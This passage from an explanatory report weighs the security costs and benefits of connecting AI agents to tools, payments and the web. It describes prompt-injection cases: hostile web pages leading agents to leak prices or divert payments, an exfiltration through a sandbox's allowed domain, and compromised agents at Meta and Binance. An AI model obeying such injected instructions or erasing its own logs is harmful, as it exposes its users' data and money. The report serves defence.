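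The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of the agents allowed to operate. If a subagent that reads web pages has its own key, the payments server can refuse it, and the company can cancel that key without stopping the other agents. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there, or on whose behalf. The misled procurement agent that changed Harrow's bank details had a valid identity. A useful check would also have confirmed that someone at the company had requested the change.

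The guidance gives no figures for the overhead of these measures. They take staff time to set up and maintain, and an agent with narrow access will sometimes stop halfway through a legitimate job. But the measures need no extra model calls, and unlike CaMeL, they don't require the agent to plan everything in advance.

### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A sandbox would contain the command in a fake Sentry error report if the developer's passwords were kept outside the sandbox. It doesn't prevent harm done through a tool that the agent is allowed to use. The researchers who stole files from Claude Cowork sent them out through a domain that its sandbox allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises keeping agents in separate zones with no write access to their own logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase evidence of what it did.

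A company can make some harm reversible by keeping earlier versions of files, moving deleted records to a holding area, and delaying the first payment to any new account by a day. The delay gives the real supplier or the bank time to raise an alarm, and it is usually acceptable for an order such as bearings that take five working days to arrive. But an email can't be recalled once an outsider has read it. These measures therefore help more with payments and deletions than with stolen data, which the company has to prevent from leaving in the first place.

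### Human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person approve actions that could do serious damage and are hard to reverse, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this choice itself can be misled into acting without it.

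Reviewers tire of checking permission requests. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of them, and Kolluri and colleagues describe people who become used to security prompts and approve them without much thought. Most requests are legitimate, so high acceptance doesn't prove carelessness, but the effect of fatigue could be large. Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 90 per cent of hostile requests and a tired one catches 50 per cent. The tired reviewer then lets through five times as many attacks under the same procedure.

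Information-flow labels can reduce the number of approval requests, since software can approve any call that satisfies the rules. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent running o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 on average across the whole benchmark. Adding labels cut this to 32.4, and FIDES cut it to 18.8, with about the same number of tasks completed. If a company handles 10,000 such requests a year at 30 seconds each, the reduction from 48.2 to 18.8 would save about 51 of the 83 hours spent on them.

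Earlier studies found that these defences reduced completed tasks by up to 30 per cent, but they compared a defended agent working alone with an undefended one that nobody had to supervise. In the newer results, an undefended agent that must ask before each consequential action completes only 24.3 per cent of tasks without help, while Prudentia, the researchers' extension of FIDES, completes 59.1 per cent. Prudentia takes the rules into account when planning, and can ask a person to vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. For a to-do list of ten items, it asks one question instead of ten, but the person has to read the whole list carefully because the approval would also cover any hostile item.

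The experiment assumed that people always decide correctly, but their decisions depend on what they see. In the WhatsApp attack, the stolen messages were off the edge of the confirmation window. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where each piece of data came from, using labels that an attacker can't alter. This would also help with false content, which none of the other defences reliably stops. If the manager sees only "cheaper offer, delivery in three days", they have little reason to object. If the screen also shows that both facts come from the supplier's own web page and that the company has never bought from that supplier, the manager knows what to check before ordering.

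## Deciding whether a connection is worth adding

It takes a manager time to check where each offer came from. The company could avoid that work by never letting the agent read suppliers' web pages, but it would then miss the cheaper offers on them. For any connection x, the company can compare the agent with and without it:

value of adding x = ΔB − ΔC − ΔL

Here ΔB is the yearly gain from better decisions and saved work, ΔC is the extra running cost, and ΔL is the rise in expected yearly loss from errors and attacks. All three are changes for the whole agent, so if a new tool makes an old one more dangerous, the extra loss counts against the new tool.

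### Two good tools that make a bad pair

Suppose the procurement agent starts with no outside connections. It reads employees' requests and drafts orders, and a clerk checks, sends and pays for them. The company places 1,000 orders a year, averaging €620. The figures that follow are invented.

The company could add read-only access to a database of its contract prices. As in the earlier example, this corrects 240 overpayments of €12.40 and causes 14 new ones. If the database costs €300 a year to run, the connection is worth about €2,500 after that cost. Outsiders can't write to the database or see the agent's drafts, so the expected loss from attacks is close to zero.

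Open web search finds a cheaper offer on 100 orders, saving €40 on each and €4,000 in total. It costs €600 to run because web pages are long, and out-of-date pages lead to €300 of bad purchases, which leaves €3,100. Suppose the agent also reads 100 hostile pages a year and follows the instructions on one of them. Without the database, the agent has no secrets to leak, so the page can only make it recommend a bad supplier, at a cost of €300.

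If the agent has both tools, the same hostile page can make it request a web address that contains contract prices. Suppose a leak costs the company €6,000 a year in worse terms, because suppliers now know what their rivals charge.

| Connections | Gain after running costs and errors | Expected loss from attacks | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price database | €2,500 | €0 | €2,500 |
| Web search | €3,100 | €300 | €2,800 |
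| Both | €5,600 | €6,000 | −€400 |
| Both, but the agent can't write its own web addresses | €5,600 | €300 | €5,300 |

Each tool is worth adding alone, but adding both leaves the company worse off than adding neither, so reviewing them separately would give the wrong answer. The last row shows that the company can keep both gains and close most of the route for leaking data if the search tool opens only addresses that appeared in its own results. The table leaves out that gains can also interact. For example, an agent that knows the contract price is better at spotting a cheaper offer.

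With the database already connected, unrestricted web search is worth adding only if fewer than about 0.52 attacks succeed a year, or one hostile page in 190. The rates measured for Claude Fable 5.1 would give between 0.07 and 12.8 successful attacks a year, depending on the attacker. The company should add web search at the low end, where the expected loss is €420, but clearly not at the high end, even though a price list is worth less to the next thief once it has leaked.

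### The power to pay

Suppose the company keeps both tools, with the restriction on web addresses, and considers letting the agent pay suppliers without the clerk. This would save five minutes an order, or 83 hours a year, worth €3,000. Running the connection would cost €200. Because some bank details in the contract records are old, the agent would also send two payments a year to the wrong account, at a cost of €1,240. The clerk would have caught these errors. If the agent read nothing from outside the company, the power to pay would be worth €1,560.

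But the agent does read the web. If one attack a year succeeds and diverts an ordinary payment of €620, the value falls to €940. There is also a small chance, q, that in any year an attacker gets the agent to empty the company's €200,000 account. The connection breaks even when

q = 940 / 200,000 = 0.47 per cent

which is about one such theft in 213 years. The company can't learn from its own experience whether q is above or below that figure. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below, someone would have to watch about 640 similar agents for a year and see no large theft at all.

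Suppose the company thinks there's a 90 per cent chance that q is only 0.1 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent because the agent has a weakness nobody has found. On the likelier view, the expected large loss is €200 a year and the agent should make a profit. Averaged over both views, q is 0.59 per cent and the expected loss is €1,180, so the €940 gain becomes a €240 loss. The less likely view accounts for €1,000 of the expected loss. If losing €200,000 would bankrupt a company, it should give the risk even more weight than this average does.

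The company could limit the agent to €3,000 of payments a day and check the bank statement every week, so a thief could take at most €15,000 in five working days. On busy days the agent would reach the limit, and the clerk would have to pay about a fifth of all orders.

It could also move payment to a separate agent, which would add €400 to running costs. If that agent accepts ordinary messages from the first one, it can still receive a fraudster's demand. The second agent could instead accept only an order number, a supplier number and an amount, and look up the account in a list that the accounts department maintains. The clerk would then pay new suppliers, who receive a tenth of the orders.

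| How the agent pays | Work saved | Running cost | Wrong accounts | Small frauds and bad orders | Large theft | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | €3,000 | €200 | €1,240 | €620 | €1,180 | −€240 |
| Daily limit | €2,400 | €200 | €992 | €620 | €89 | €499 |
| Separate agent, ordinary messages | €3,000 | €600 | €1,240 | €620 | €1,180 | −€640 |
| Separate agent, fixed fields | €2,700 | €600 | €0 | €300 | €0 | €1,800 |

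The zero for large theft in the last row is slightly too low, because an intruder could still change the supplier list, although a web page couldn't. The remaining cost comes mostly from bad orders from genuine suppliers, which no clerk checks any more. The daily limit and the fixed fields also make the decision easier, because the company no longer needs a good estimate of q. With the daily limit, q would have to exceed 3.9 per cent a year before letting the agent pay lost the company money.

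### Three views on how widely to connect

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies give the strictest advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also ask organisations to consider dropping or simplifying a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their advice to favour "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

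This advice makes sense if attack rates are unknown and the worst loss is enormous. The agencies wrote partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, whose worst loss might be a power cut across a city. For them, almost any plausible q is too high. The advice fits the bearing buyer less well. Contract prices are confidential, so a strict reading would exclude even the read-only database, which was the safest addition in the example. A company also can't label a task "low-risk" without looking at what else the agent can reach. The agencies do recommend giving an agent more access in stages, so a company could start with the database and check the results before adding more.

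Willison advises users who assemble their own tools never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. His reasoning assumes that attackers keep trying until an attack gets past the filter.

Willison's rule can be applied without estimating q, and in the example it gives the right answer about the database and the web. When Willison wrote the rule in June 2025, he thought there was a very good chance that a model would obey a hostile web page. That is no longer true of the strongest models facing known attacks, but their results against adaptive attackers still support his view. Following the rule sacrifices the most value when the attack rate is low and the three abilities are very useful together.

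Companies that sell broadly connected agents are betting on that case. OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, in September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

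To do this, the dot needs the user's purchase records, the shop's web pages and a way to contact the shop. These are Willison's three abilities, and without any one of them the dot could not get the refund. OpenAI relies on controls instead of removing an ability. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do alone, and that a separate check runs before it acts. The case for Dots therefore assumes that few attacks succeed and that approval keeps most losses small. If a user gains $300 a year from the dot and a takeover of their accounts would cost $10,000, the dot is worth connecting if the yearly chance of a takeover is below 3 per cent. If the dot can reach $100,000 and a takeover would lose all of it, that chance must be below 0.3 per cent.

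Meta makes a similar bet with Muse, a personal agent it launched the same month. Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, which also holds the user's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). This helps keep each agent away from other users' data, but a misled agent still has its own user's data on the same machine. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a Meta vice-president hopes that an account of the design will show people how much they can trust the agent.

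Two weeks after the launch, Patrick Wardle showed that malware already running on a Mac could capture the token that controls Muse, and he used a hijacked session to locate a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the flaw within a day (Columbus (2026), *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). In November, other researchers described a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats (Fadilpašić (2026), *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*). Neither finding gives an attack rate, but both show that q includes faults in the ordinary software around the model, which tests of the model alone would miss.

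### How far to blame the AI tool at Binance

The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 is the largest loss so far in which a company's own AI tool played a part. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, quotes the exchange listing "compromised internal AI tooling" as one of five techniques, alongside fake interviews and malicious downloads. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the sequence:

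1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who did what on the team.
2. In September, a fake recruiter interviewed another engineer, who downloaded a coding "assignment" containing malware onto his work computer.
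3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to access an internal AI tool, and through it compromised the computers of two wallet engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose computer held a token for deploying software.
4. On 29 October, they used the stolen credentials to deploy a malicious program and began emptying the wallets.

Ori Segal, whose company Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, thinks only the third step was new. He says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that none of the others "required a model". He thinks security experts have spent years asking what attackers can do with AI and have paid little attention to what attackers can do with their victims' AI.

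A new step isn't necessarily a decisive one. The tool's share of the blame depends on whether the attackers could have reached the two wallet engineers some other way. Let t be their chance of doing so with the tool and r their chance without it. If the rest of the plan was equally likely to work either way, then

share of the risk due to the tool = 1 − r/t

If r was 80 per cent and t was 90 per cent, the tool accounts for 11 per cent of the risk, or about $0.7 billion of the loss. If r was only 20 per cent and t was 80 per cent, it accounts for 75 per cent, or $4.7 billion. The first step suggests that r was well above zero, since the attackers had already infected one of the two computers in June without any AI tool. Binance caught them that time, but in October they had nine days before the theft began, so the tool may have helped them more by going unnoticed than by giving them access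 they could not otherwise have gained.

The tool affected the chance of a theft far more than its size, which depended on what the stolen credentials allowed. Segal calls the deployment permission over-broad, and Greig reports that the first transactions took almost $400 million, only about 6 per cent of the total. Binance then lost time working out, during the attack, how to revoke access. A withdrawal limit that no single deployment could override, or a rehearsed way to shut down the signing service, would have reduced the loss whichever route the attackers took. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls and tightened the controls on its wallets.

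Even one per cent of the blame for a $6.3 billion loss amounts to $63 million, which is a lot to weigh against the engineering time an internal tool saves. Before the theft, though, Binance would have had to multiply that figure by the chance that attackers would reach the tool.

### Who pays when it goes wrong

In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance promised to use its emergency fund and its own money to cover all losses. The company that ran the AI tool therefore paid for the theft, which gives it a strong reason to connect the next tool carefully. The theft still affected customers, because Binance suspended withdrawals. It announced on 26 November that it had restored them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026).

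The party that decides on a connection often doesn't bear the whole loss it can cause. Suppose half of the €6,000 cost of leaked contract prices falls on Harrow, whose other customers now demand the same discount. The manufacturer counts only its own €3,000, so adding unrestricted web search to the database looks €100 better than leaving it out. When Harrow's loss is included, adding it leaves the two companies €2,900 worse off overall. The developer of a free currency converter may count no loss, because the payments the converter corrupts belong to other people.

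Personal agents can harm people who never chose to use them. A Muse user's messages contain other people's secrets. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) warns that the agent's memory could draw on information about the user's friends, relatives and contacts. These people get none of the refunds and can't disconnect anything.

The maker of a personal agent can judge rare losses better than its users can. Columbus reports 2.5 million downloads of Muse in 13 days. If each download were one user and each user had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a serious theft, a typical user would never experience one, but Meta would see about 2,500 a year. It could measure the rate and improve the product. Whether it has a financial reason to do so depends on whether it compensates victims. After the flaw in the Mac app, Meta added clearer safety warnings (The News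 International, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure*, 2026). Warnings help users who can act on them, but they also leave users with more of the responsibility.

When agents from several companies handle one payment and it goes wrong, the victim may not be able to show who was at fault. The Australian Signals Directorate describes planning, retrieval and execution agents that each make part of a decision and leave fragmented logs, so nobody can tell which one caused the error. The agencies advise organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. For the manufacturer, that means agreeing with its bank and Harrow, before the agent sends any money, who pays if €620 is misdirected.

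Segal points out that engineers who suspect a fake interview must admit to job hunting to report it, and that their reluctance to do so gives attackers more time. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.
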